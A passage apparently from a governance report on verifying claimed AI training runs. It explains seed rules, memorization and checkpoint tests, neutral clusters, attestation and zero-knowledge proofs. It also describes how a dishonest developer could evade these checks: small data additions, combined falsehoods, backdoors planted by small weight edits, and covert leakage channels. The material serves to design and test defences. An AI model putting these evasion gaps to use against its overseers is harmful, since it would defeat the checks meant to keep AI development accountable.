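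The Prover can still try many seeds. There are about 4.3 billion values of s_rand, and any harmless edit to the data allows another 4.3 billion tries. But if the hash function behaves ideally, the Prover has no faster way to find a useful seed than trial and error, and it has to train a model to test each one.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that a developer starting from random weights would almost never arrive at the weights it wants. This is not true of the toy model, which moves towards the same best value of *w* from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough. Neural networks, however, have many equivalent solutions. In a layer with ten units, the units can be rearranged in 3.6 million ways without changing the network's output, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of these versions. Real layers have thousands of units. The argument depends on the assumption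 that the versions lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues leave for future work to examine. They also acknowledge that no real hash function behaves exactly like the ideal one in their analysis.

Verification would have another gap if someone found a way to make data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction almost regardless of their values. Choi and colleagues know of no such method. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could check for its use by computing a sample of gradients and seeing whether they are unusually alike.

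The rule also works for datasets that arrive in stages, because the Prover can compute a new seed for each one before training on it. Each dataset has to be large enough that the Prover cannot try all its possible orders. Some developers deliberately order their data, for example from easy to hard. Baker and colleagues note that the rule is feasible only to a limited extent in such cases.

### The memorization test

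The seed rule fixes the order in which the Prover should have used the data. To find out whether it really did, the Verifier can use the fact that a model fits the texts it has just trained on unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this for a text *d* and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

A low loss means a good fit, so M is high when the model fits *d* better than similar texts it has never trained on. The difference between neighbouring checkpoints is more informative:

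Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

The following numbers are invented, but show how this works for a text that the record places in segment *i*:

| Checkpoint | Average validation loss | Loss on d | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the segment | 3.30 | 3.28 | 0.02 |
| After it, if the model trained on d | 3.25 | 3.10 | 0.15 |
| After it, if the model did not | 3.25 | 3.23 | 0.02 |

The loss on *d* falls in both cases because the model has improved overall. It falls faster than the validation loss only in the first case, so Δ is 0.13 there and 0 in the second. Individual texts vary a lot, so the Verifier has to look at many of them.

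Choi and colleagues looked for this effect in the 18 segments of the GPT-2 run described earlier. On average, M for a segment's texts was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then gradually declined as the model forgot them. The effect also appeared in a run that went through the data twice. It disappeared when they grouped the texts by a random order instead of the true one, which indicates that the effect depends on when the model trained on each text.

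The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger models. Near the end of training, it had faded considerably in the smallest model, where the learning rate had become low, but it was still clear in the largest. A sample of 1% of each segment's texts was usually enough to detect the pattern, and 0.1% was sometimes enough.

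The Verifier can use the same measurement to check whether a checkpoint fits the data order set by the seed. It first estimates the median Δ across the whole training set at that checkpoint. If the recorded order is wrong, texts from the segment being checked should exceed the median only about half the time, and the chance that at least 70 out of 100 exceed it is about 1 in 25,000. The test identifies the segment in which the model trained on a text, but not the exact step, so the Prover has to save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data.

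### Data the Prover left out

A Prover may claim more training than it did, for example to get credit for safety training it never did. It may also skip declared data to make room for undeclared data. Choi and colleagues use Δ to estimate how much of a segment the Prover could have skipped.

The Verifier finds the value below which the lowest 10% of validation texts fall. A text the model has just trained on will rarely have such a low Δ, but a skipped text behaves like a validation text and has a 10% chance. Suppose only 0.5% of the texts in an honest segment fall below the mark. If the Prover skipped half the segment, the share rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.25%. Dividing the observed share by 10% gives an upper estimate of the fraction skipped:

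| Segment | Share below the mark | Upper estimate of skipped data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5% | 5% |
| Half skipped | 5.25% | 52.5% |

In the GPT-2 experiments, Choi and colleagues omitted 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. An estimate based on 1% of the data consistently separated the honest segments from the others, including those with only 5% missing. For honest segments, it also gave a tight limit on the share of missing data in the two larger Pythia models, but not in the one with 70 million weights. In the largest model, the limit was still only about 5% with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so a developer might not have to save checkpoints very often.

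The estimate is only an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that data are missing. The Verifier would re-run the segment to find out. The derivation also assumes that the skipped texts are a random sample of the segment, which is a weak point because the Prover chooses what to skip and has no reason to choose at random.

### Changes in the weights between checkpoints

The remaining tests compare the checkpoints with one another. The Verifier computes the distance ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ for every segment and looks for values that stand out from their neighbours. It also checks that the validation loss changes smoothly.

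Choi and colleagues first simulated a transcript that switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The distance jumped at the switch. The memorization scores also revealed the switch, because later checkpoints showed no trace of the data from before it, whereas a model from a genuine run forgets earlier segments only gradually.

A Prover could try to hide the jump by inventing checkpoints in between. In a simulation of this, the invented checkpoints had a validation loss that looked normal, but they failed the memorization test because they had not been trained on the recorded data. This happened with both GPT-2 and the Pythia model with a billion weights.

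Undeclared data are harder to find. The Verifier cannot compute memorization scores for texts it does not have, and the scores for the declared texts looked normal even when Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to a segment. But the extra training moved the weights visibly further in GPT-2, both with more text of the same kind and with the small addition from GitHub. In the smallest Pythia model, they added about 3% more data to one segment, and how far the weights moved stood out when that segment was in the middle of training.

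The two versions of the paper differ on how sensitive this test is. In the preprint, Choi and colleagues write that re-running a segment reveals even small amounts of added data. In the conference version, they claim only that the distance grows noticeably if the added data are substantial or of a different kind. They add that the Verifier has to know what distance to expect, and may have to re-run several segments to estimate it. If a Prover removes the same amount of declared data to keep the distance normal, the test for omitted data may detect the removal.

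Together, the tests found the following:

| False record | Memorization scores | Distance between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Earlier data leave no trace after the join | Large jump |
| Invented checkpoints | No peak for the segment's own data | May look normal |
| Omitted data | More low scores than in an honest segment | Smaller, though other changes can mask this |
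| Added data | Normal | Larger if the addition is substantial |

### The cost of testing every segment

Choi and colleagues calculate that these tests require 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For each segment, the Verifier computes four sets of losses, each on a sample equal in size to 1% of the segment's data: the segment's own texts at the checkpoint before it, the same texts at the checkpoint after it, validation texts at the later checkpoint, and texts from the whole training set at the later checkpoint. The Verifier already has the validation losses at the earlier checkpoint from the previous segment. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a full training step because it doesn't require a gradient. The total is therefore 4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%.

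This figure leaves out the re-runs and the hashing, though the hashing takes little compute. Each of the 18 GPT-2 segments is 5.6% of the training, so re-running just one takes four times as much compute as all the statistical tests. The total therefore depends heavily on how many honest segments the tests wrongly flag. Choi and colleagues leave the thresholds for the distance test to future work, so the compute needed for a complete check is still unknown.

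### Falsehoods the tests would miss

Like re-runs, these tests miss small additions. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiments was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, roughly the length of 200 novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small direct changes to the weights, which could plant a backdoor, would also escape detection.

Choi and colleagues list several other gaps. A Prover might combine several kinds of falsehood so that each hides the signs of another, or temporarily train with settings other than those it reports. They did not explore whether a Prover could do either without making the model worse. The seed rule requires the data to exist before training, which excludes reinforcement learning. The experiments cover only language models that trained on their data once or twice. The memorization test may need changes for image models, which often go through a smaller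 dataset many times.

Baker and colleagues point out another possible deception, in which the recorded code appears to train a model but does something else. A re-run would faithfully repeat it. The seed rule and the memorization test might reveal this, though Choi and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. Baker and colleagues also propose checking that the code has the structure of ordinary training. One part should compute the loss from the weights and a batch, another the gradient of that loss, and a third should update the weights using only a simple function of present and past gradients. If the cluster enforces this division during a re-run, the code has far fewer ways to bring in weights from elsewhere.

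A Verifier could add further tests, for example checking whether the loss falls as quickly as it normally does for a model of that size, or whether changing part of the data has the expected effect. Researchers have described the existing defences as powerful, but they have tested them only to a limited extent, and nobody knows which set of tests would be enough.

### Evidence from later research

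Experiments can partly measure how close a false record can come to an honest one. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors from honest re-runs with the errors that arise when a record names substitute data, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They used small models for tables, images and text, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, and checked one training step at a time.

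When the substitutes replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest error in 32-bit training and in one 16-bit format, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits. A Verifier that had measured the honest error would easily have noticed. Substitutions were hardest to detect when they replaced a single example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16. The error was then sometimes no larger than the honest one, depending on the example and the stage of training. Examples that the model already predicted well were the easiest to replace undetected, because they hardly affected the weights. But the same example returns in every pass through the data, so a false record would have to escape detection each time, including early in training, when the example still has a large effect.

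Suliman and colleagues also show how easily a Verifier can set the wrong tolerance. For one image model, honest errors were around 10⁻⁸ when the same Nvidia chip repeated the step, but could reach 10⁻⁶ between two types of chip. A Verifier that based its tolerance only on its own chip would reject an honest developer that had used the other. Their results are encouraging for checks of single steps, but are weaker evidence about segments of 1,000 steps, in which rounding differences have time to grow.

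Suliman and colleagues also studied whether two different batches can have exactly the same gradient. For simple networks, there may be infinitely many such batches if the data can take any numerical value, but real data is more restricted. A pixel, for example, has to be a whole number from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a valid substitute batch may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but have not proved it. A proof would help establish uniqueness without relying on the seed rule.

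Chang, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025) that existing schemes rely on intuition and observation, so others quickly break schemes that first seemed secure. They examined one scheme that uses six statistical properties of a record's checkpoints to judge whether it is honest. When they saved checkpoints only every five passes through the data, five of the properties were the same for an honest and a forged record. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should have been smaller in the honest record, but it was 0.021 there and 0.019 in the forged one. A Verifier should therefore not treat small, uniform distances as evidence of honesty.

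Chang and colleagues' own test uses artificial data instead of the real training data. The verifier tries to construct data that would move the model along the recorded path, trains new models on it and measures their accuracy. If the path came from honest training, it should contain enough information about the real data for the new models to do well. Chang and colleagues derive this criterion mathematically from stated assumptions, which makes it easier to see where it could fail.

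The experiments covered three types of image classifier and two datasets, with seven forged records for each combination. With the largest sets of artificial images (500 or 1,000), the new models were most accurate for the honest record in all six combinations, with 1.07 to 1.41 times the accuracy of the best forgery. With 10 or 100 images, at least one forgery gave higher accuracy than the honest record in every usable test on the simpler dataset.

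Chang and colleagues designed the test for ownership disputes, in which the verifier picks the best of several competing records. It is harder for a regulator to use, because a regulator usually has only one record. Like the original proof-of-learning work, Chang and colleagues also assume that a forger wants to use fewer resources than honest training requires. Baker and colleagues suggest that compute accounting could make this assumption more realistic for a regulator, because it would leave the Prover little computing power to construct a false record.

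Researchers continue to develop proof-of-learning. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) still relies on random checks of committed stages of training. The approach has grown from one check to several, and the evidence for it comes from experiments that used small models and known kinds of forgery.

### Keeping some of the tests secret

Provers can try to defeat any published scheme, so Shavit suggests that a Verifier might keep some tests secret. A Prover that would cheat only if it could still appear compliant could then not be sure that its forgery would pass. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that the Verifier could arrange for the data and code to be stored securely and examine them again when methods have improved. A Prover that can defeat today's tests could then still be caught by later ones.

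Secrecy cannot help with uniqueness, because the Prover has to know the seed rule to follow it. Secrecy is also a poor substitute for public scrutiny. Independent researchers found the flaws in the original proof-of-learning check because its designers had published it. A secret test may have flaws that only a capable Prover discovers, or it may wrongly flag honest developers without anyone outside noticing. When states verify each other's training, each is likely to be both Prover and Verifier, so its experts will probably think of many of the same tests as the other side's.

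The secret test has to run on the Prover's weights and data, but the Prover will not want to give an unknown program access to them. Baker and colleagues expect that a trusted cluster could protect both the Verifier's tests and the Prover's files. Even then, the Prover would need some assurance that the test does not leak information through its results.

The Verifier can get much of the benefit of secret tests from published ones by choosing at random, after the commitment, which texts to sample, which checkpoints to compare and where to set the 10% mark. If it also uses secret tests, it could use them only to select segments for re-execution. Any accusation would then rest on a re-run whose method both sides know, and the Verifier would not have to reveal why it chose that segment.

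## Who can trust the cluster, and how to need less trust

The re-runs take place on a cluster that holds the Prover's weights and data and gives the Verifier a result. A cluster that computes wrongly may pass a false record or fail an accurate one, so the Verifier demands integrity, meaning that the cluster runs the agreed program on the committed files and reports the true result. The Prover demands confidentiality, meaning that only this result leaves the cluster, because a leak may give the Verifier a copy of the model.

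A cluster that only one side trusts is easy to build. If the Verifier built and ran it, the Verifier could trust the results, but the Prover would be loading its secrets onto the other side's computers. If the Prover built and ran it, the secrets would be safe, but the Prover could rig the machines to report "passed" whatever the files contained.

Features that reassure one side often worry the other. Detailed logs would help the Verifier investigate a strange result, but they would contain traces of the Prover's data and weights. A filter that the Prover installs on the outgoing cable would block hidden messages, but it could also change "failed" to "passed".

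A re-run on hardware that only one side trusts still gives the Verifier some evidence. If only the Verifier trusts the machines, it knows which program ran and can believe the result, but the Prover bears all the risk. If only the Prover trusts them, the Verifier sees hashes of the input and output files, plus what it can observe from outside, such as the amount of data and the running time. A matching hash then shows that the machines output the recorded weights, but they may have returned a stored copy without doing any training.

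### Safeguards for a shared cluster

The cluster in Shavit's procedure has no connection to the outside world, but the Prover's files have to get in and the result has to get out. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests one-way optical links, which have a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. An optical splitter, like the one in the data-center gateway, lets the Prover check that no signal travels the wrong way. These parts contain no logic, so both sides can examine them thoroughly.

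A machine can also send signals through radio waves or its power draw, so Cankaya recommends jamming and power-line filters. Some leakage will probably remain. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, but 100 kilobytes of source code would take 13 minutes. An air gap therefore protects the weights much better than the methods used to train them. It also prevents the Verifier from monitoring the machines remotely, so the Verifier has to send people.

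The Prover wants its files gone when the check ends, so the cluster should have no lasting storage. The Verifier wants the memory to be empty before the check starts, because a machine with hidden data could have the recorded answer ready. Both therefore benefit from erasure they can confirm. One method is to fill the whole memory with new data and then request the contents of random locations within a time limit. A machine that secretly kept other data would not have room for all the new data.

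*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, applies this method to Nvidia's GB200 system. All the devices have to be wiped at the same time, because an attacker could otherwise move data from one to another. A full wipe of a rack would take about 24 hours and would apparently miss more than 100 terabytes, mostly spare space inside the drives, which is enough for a hundred copies of the trillion-weight model. Without the drives, the wipe would take about 43 minutes, which is a good reason to leave them out. The disadvantage is that an erased cluster holds no evidence, so if the Verifier later doubts a result, it can only repeat the check with files that the Prover still has.

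Each "passed" or "failed" result is one bit, so a thousand checks reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. But a Verifier that could choose its tests freely could learn a lot from so few bits. It could test whether a secret setting is above or below some value, halving the range each time, and identify one value among a million in 20 tests. The Prover therefore needs to approve the test program in advance. Cankaya points out that a deliberate fault can also carry one bit to the Verifier, and proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to expect.

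The short answer is also a problem for the Verifier, who cannot tell from "failed" whether the record is false or something malfunctioned. A dishonest Prover could blame a hardware fault, but the agreement will collapse if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends when the cause is identified. For example, the cluster might reveal only the hashes of the disputed data.

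Somebody also has to guard the cluster. A neutral state or an international body could do it, but both sides would have to trust it to resist pressure and espionage, and handling several rivals' models would make it an unusually attractive target for spies. Under joint custody, guards from both sides watch the machines and each other, and nobody works on the machines alone. This requires less trust in outsiders, but either side can halt the checks by withdrawing its guards. Cankaya would put the audit room inside the Prover's facility and let the Prover insist on inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another. For checks on models' answers, the room might hold only three racks of servers, so strict security would be far easier there than in a whole data center.

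The machines may contain hidden circuits or transmitters. The two sides can buy more servers than they need and randomly choose which go into the cluster and which go to a laboratory. Neither side should control the draw. The coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for their data-center gateway would work here. Each side commits to a secret number. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the Prover chose 1011 and the Verifier 0110, the result is 1101, or 13, so server 13 goes to the laboratory. A side that chooses its number at random can be sure the result is random, whatever the other side does.

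The odds are the same as for drawing segments. Examining 25 of 100 servers will probably expose tampering with ten of them but will probably miss a single bad one, which may be enough to leak secrets. A laboratory can also miss tampering in a server it examines. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sabotage a chip without altering its layout by changing its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Cankaya considers this nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The laboratory also cannot examine a server that has already run a check, because the Prover will not let a machine that has held its weights leave the site.

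### Information barriers in nuclear disarmament

Arms-control researchers have worked on a very similar problem. Under a treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. Measuring the container's radiation would help, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a set of electronics between the radiation detector and the inspectors that analyses the measurement and shows them only a green or red light. It might test whether the container holds plutonium with the mix of isotopes that weapons use. Britain and Norway are among the countries that have developed prototypes.

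The inspectors fear the host has rigged the box to show green every time, while the host fears the inspectors have hidden a memory or a transmitter in it. The usual remedies resemble the safeguards for a neutral cluster: very simple electronics, no lasting memory, a one-bit display and a random choice among identical boxes. The inspectors can take some boxes home and dismantle them, but a box that has measured a warhead stays with the host.

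According to Cankaya, three decades of this research have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. This is a discouraging precedent, because a neutral cluster is far more complicated than an information barrier. A simple processor can analyse a radiation measurement, but re-running training requires advanced AI chips with billions of transistors, which come from a few companies. Training software also changes constantly, so both sides would have to inspect each new version, whereas the test for plutonium can stay the same for decades.

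A leak from the cluster could also do more harm than a leaked radiation measurement of a weapon. A rival with the measurement would still have to build the weapon, but a rival that stole a model's weights would already have a working model.

The cluster's results are easier to check in one respect than measurements at a warhead site, where inspectors do not know in advance exactly what a correct measurement looks like. A computation with fixed inputs and a fixed order of operations has one correct result, so the outputs of two machines from different makers can be checked against each other. Several of the ways to reduce the trust needed rely on this.

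### Expert judgments and the first prototypes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and includes it among the projects that need an early start. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters, small ones that both sides can physically secure, as an open challenge. They expect states to be able to circumvent chip-based and sensor-based verification until there is substantial progress on such challenges. They call for pilot programs and deliberate attacks on the proposed systems.

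*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that verifying rules on AI development in data centers appears possible within a few years with a serious effort. One of its schemes requires special-purpose devices in the data centers and a "mutually verified data center" for confidential computations. The assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the optimistic one assumes that somebody builds this facility, while the other two treat building it as a major unsolved task.

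The chips are likely to be the hardest part to trust. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys possible attacks on chips, from design to manufacture, and the defences against them, and finds that no single defence is sufficient. An attacker might tamper with a circuit design that the chipmaker buys from a supplier, or swap the piece of silicon inside the finished package. Cankaya and colleagues note that a software update cannot repair such damage after the chip is installed. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and suggest that neutral authorities could do the checking. A neutral cluster would be a good candidate for the strictest level, because it needs far fewer chips than the data centers it checks.

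Some of the necessary engineering has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot system, which repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers, so it does not test re-running training.

Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed inside a government-funded research institute. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute's experts attack the verification equipment while the cluster does its normal work. The experts set the test plan, and Lucid does not review it in advance. Both sides agree before testing how the results will be published, and Amodo says negative findings will be included. Outside testers matter because a company testing its own security may overlook the same attacks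 it failed to consider in the design.

Lawfare reports another demonstration, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organizations can inspect each other's code and then run it on private data from several of them. A Prover and a Verifier would do something similar with a secret test. But these organizations were cooperating, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how well the technique would hold up against a hostile state.

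### Two separate machines instead of one trusted machine

Based on the nuclear research, Cankaya recommends that the field largely give up on processors that rival states can both trust. Instead, each side would bring its own computers to a guarded, shielded room and repeat the same computation on them. The Verifier would rely on its own machine for a correct result, and the Prover could compare that result with the one from its own machine.

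The Verifier's computer handles the Prover's files in this design, so confidentiality depends on controlling what leaves the room. A converter under the Prover's control turns the outgoing light signal into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. Sending messages at fixed or random times prevents their timing from carrying hidden information. Splitters copy the signal before and after the converter, so the Prover can confirm that the message contains only the agreed result, and the Verifier's machine can confirm that the converter has not changed it.

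Fast AI chips are too complex for even one side to secure completely, so Cankaya pairs them with a small, simple computer. The simple computer sends the inputs to the fast chips but withholds the recorded result, which it later compares with the result they return. A compromised chip therefore cannot copy the recorded result and has to do the computation to match it. This works only if the chips hold no hidden copy of the record, which is another reason to wipe their memory first.

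This arrangement doubles the computing needed for each re-run. The two machines must produce results that match bit for bit, or rounding differences would cause repeated disputes. They must also not share weaknesses, because the same back door in both could make them produce the same wrong result. This is hard to ensure because so few companies make suitable chips.

### Settling a disagreement one operation at a time

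*Verde*'s dispute procedure lets a referee with very little computing power decide which of two machines is right when they disagree. The two parties first narrow their disagreement to a single training step. They then compare hashes of each operation's result within that step, in order, until they find the first one that differs. They agree on the inputs to this operation, so the referee only has to compute it once.

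The toy model shows how this works. Two machines take the step on batch B, which holds the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 6), starting from *w* = 1.6:

| Operation | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each input by *w* | 1.6 and 4.8 | 1.6 and 4.8 |
| Subtract the correct outputs | 0.6 and −1.2 | 0.6 and −1.2 |
| Multiply each error by its input | 0.6 and −3.6 | 0.6 and −3.6 |
| Double and average | −3 | −2 |
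| Subtract a tenth of this from *w* | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The results first differ at the fourth operation. The referee doubles and averages 0.6 and −3.6, gets −3 and rules against machine 2. It does not need to examine the last operation, in which machine 2 correctly used its own wrong number. If the machines had started with different data, their first inputs would have differed, and the referee could have checked these against the hashes the Prover committed to.

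In a large model, one operation may be the multiplication of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. An ordinary processor can do this in seconds or minutes. If the two machines also identify one entry of the product where their results differ, the referee needs to do only 4,096 multiplications and add the results. A processor simple enough for an information barrier could handle that. Combining *Verde*'s procedure with Cankaya's two machines would therefore reduce the hardware that both sides must trust for a correct verdict to something close to what the nuclear researchers achieved.

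The procedure guarantees the right result only if at least one party is honest, because if all parties report the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. Rival states have little reason to collude, so this assumption suits arms control better than many commercial settings. Training must also be bitwise reproducible, which the parties can achieve with, for example, *Verde*'s RepOps library.

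Confidentiality remains a problem because the second party needs the Prover's weights and data to repeat the training. The referee also sees the inputs to the disputed operation, which may include an entire block of weights, though narrowing the dispute to one entry would reduce this to a few thousand numbers. The second party would still have to work inside a guarded room or be an organization that the Prover trusts with its files.

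### Finer checkpoints on request

The Prover can do part of the checking work on its own chips. Suppose it saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. After the Verifier picks a segment, the Prover repeats the segment, saves a checkpoint every ten steps and commits to the hashes of all of them. The Verifier then picks five of the 100 ten-step stretches at random, and the neutral cluster re-runs only those. The cluster computes 50 steps instead of 1,000 and receives only a twentieth of the segment's data, though it still has to load the full weights. The Prover has to run the segment one extra time.

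This is a weaker test than re-running the whole segment. A Prover who fakes a segment has to depart from honest training somewhere in it, but could do so in a single stretch, which five draws would have only a 5% chance of including. As with whole segments, the Verifier should therefore also compare the distances between the new checkpoints.

A more careful Prover could spread the departure across all 100 stretches. Suppose the cluster tolerates an error of 5% of each stretch's movement. If each stretch moves the weights the same distance in a random direction, the whole segment moves them only about ten times that distance. But 100 shifts in the same direction, each 5% of that distance, add up to five times the distance. If later training doesn't undo them, the Prover could falsify about half of the segment's movement without failing any of the short re-runs. The tolerance therefore has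 to become much stricter as the stretches get shorter.

Bitwise reproducible training would remove this opportunity. When the Prover repeated a segment, it would have to end at exactly the recorded checkpoint, and the cluster would accept only an exact match for each stretch it re-ran. If results vary between runs, the Verifier also needs a tolerance for the gap between the Prover's second run and the original checkpoint.

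### Hardware attestation

A chip can provide evidence about the software it is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains trusted execution environments (TEEs), which isolate a program from the machine's operator. The chip records which software is running and signs this record, called an attestation, with a key unique to the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip can then check the record without trusting the operator.

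An attestation from the neutral cluster would let the Prover confirm, before sending its files, that the machines were running only the agreed program. The Prover could then encrypt the files so that only this program could read them. The Verifier could use the attestation to confirm that its result came from the same program. The extra hardware cost may be small, since Lawfare notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer this kind of confidential computing.

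An attestation shows which program ran but not whether the program does what it should, so both sides still have to inspect the code. They also have to trust the manufacturer, which installs the keys and might give in to government pressure. Unlimited physical access can also undermine attestation, just as Shavit warns it can defeat a chip's other protections.

That last weakness matters less in a neutral cluster than in the Prover's data center. Aguirre and Millet used attestation to link training inputs to the resulting weights, and their evidence came from a machine the developer controlled. In a neutral cluster, both sides guard the room, so neither is ever alone with the chips. Attestation therefore works best as an addition to physical security. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, minimal versions of these techniques should be available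 soon, but existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could make the neutral cluster unnecessary, because the files would never leave the Prover's machines. The Prover would prove a statement such as "I have two checkpoints and a list of batches that match these hashes, and ten steps of this training program turn the first checkpoint into the second." The Verifier could then check the proof on its own computer.

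The proof does reveal some of the program. Standard systems build the network's design, such as its number of layers, into the equations that the Verifier checks, so the design has to be public. Cankaya describes newer work on image-recognition networks that hides everything about the design except its approximate size.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing the proofs take. Cankaya uses measurements from zkLLM, a system that proves a finished model computed its output correctly. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, one proof took about 803 seconds on one chip, so a chip could produce about 108 a day. Checking a random sample of the model's answers makes this more practical. Ten chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day, and if every proof succeeded, the Verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.28% of the model's answers that day broke the rules.

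Proving a training step takes longer than proving an output, because a step covers a whole batch and takes about three times as much computation per text as producing an output. If proving time grew in proportion, proving one training step on 1,000 texts would take about 28 days on one chip, and proving a segment of 1,000 steps would take 76 years. But if the Prover had committed to the weights after every step, the Verifier could ask for proofs of 29 random steps. These proofs would take about 2.2 chip-years, or less than a day on 1,000 chips, and would have a 95% chance of exposing a record in which 10% of the steps were false.

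That estimate is probably optimistic. Proof systems are most efficient with whole numbers, but training uses rounded decimals. In informal tests on very small models in 2026, proving a chip's exact arithmetic took about ten times as long as proving a whole-number version of the model, and over a million times as long as the original computation. The whole-number version gives slightly different results from the real model, though, so the Verifier would again need a tolerance. A mistake in the equations could also let the Prover prove a false statement, so independent scrutiny of the proof software is essential.

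In a 2026 design for frontier training, the developer would produce proofs throughout the run. One would cover the starting state, others would cover training steps, and a third type would show that the run continued to obey agreed rules. The design's estimates are about three years to a deployable proof of concept, compared with six to ten for purpose-built verification chips, and less than 10% extra work for the developer. It also lists thirteen unsolved research and engineering problems, so the 10% is better read as a target than a forecast.

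## Scaling the check to the largest models

The neutral cluster has to load a checkpoint and re-run a segment of training within a reasonable time. For GPT-2, with 124 million weights, a checkpoint takes up less than two gigabytes and a few chips are enough. The largest models need far more storage and many more chips, and developers train them in ways that are harder to repeat.

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, illustrates the scale. Shavit projects 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a trillion-weight model trained in the same proportions as Chinchilla, so this run uses about four times as much compute. If every weight takes part in processing every token, the run covers about 83 trillion tokens. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for one another. If each H100 therefore averages 40% of its full speed, training on 100,000 of them takes 145 days.

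### Storage or recomputation

A checkpoint of this model takes 14 terabytes, or 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself in a 16-bit format, 4 for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. The table shows how the number of checkpoints would affect a check on a neutral cluster of 1,000 H100s, also running at 40% of full speed. The last column assumes 29 draws, which give a 95% chance of catching a record that is 10% invented.

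| Checkpoints | Time between them | Storage | Re-running one segment | Re-running 29 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 hours | 14 petabytes | 14 days | 420 days |
| 10,000 | 21 minutes | 140 petabytes | 35 hours | 42 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 1.4 exabytes | 3.5 hours | 4 days |

Saving ten times as many checkpoints takes ten times the storage and cuts the re-run time to a tenth. The check would take longer than the training with only 1,000 checkpoints and less than a week with 100,000. But to save 100,000, the developer would have to write 112 gigabytes a second for almost five months, filling 1.4 exabytes (1.4 million terabytes) of hard drives. Those drives would cost €25 million at about €18 per terabyte, the price Cankaya and colleagues used for their traffic records.

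Even shorter segments would help little. The cluster has to load the checkpoints at both ends of each segment, which takes about 37 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. With a million checkpoints, the cluster would spend more time loading each segment's two checkpoints than re-running the segment.

A developer can also save fewer checkpoints and recompute the missing ones when the Verifier needs them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that does this by starting from the nearest earlier checkpoint. In the example, if the developer kept 1,000 checkpoints and the Verifier wanted to test one hundredth of a segment, the neutral cluster would first have to train for about seven days on average to reach the start of that stretch, then another 3.5 hours for the test.

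If the Prover instead repeated the segment on its own chips, it could supply the finer checkpoints in 3.5 hours. Choi and colleagues suggest subdividing again until the check is small enough for the Verifier to run. If it repeated 29 segments, the Prover would redo 2.9% of its training.

Longer segments can save a lot of storage. In fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3, a language model, *OVIG* compared keeping evidence for every step with keeping it only for every 2,000th step. The longer interval cut storage and transmission by a factor of 1,996, and the checks still caught every attack in the tests. The checks added 14.3% to the computation of unverified training, not counting the computation needed to set the tolerance. But longer segments may also need a looser tolerance, and the fine-tuning results may not hold for a full training run.

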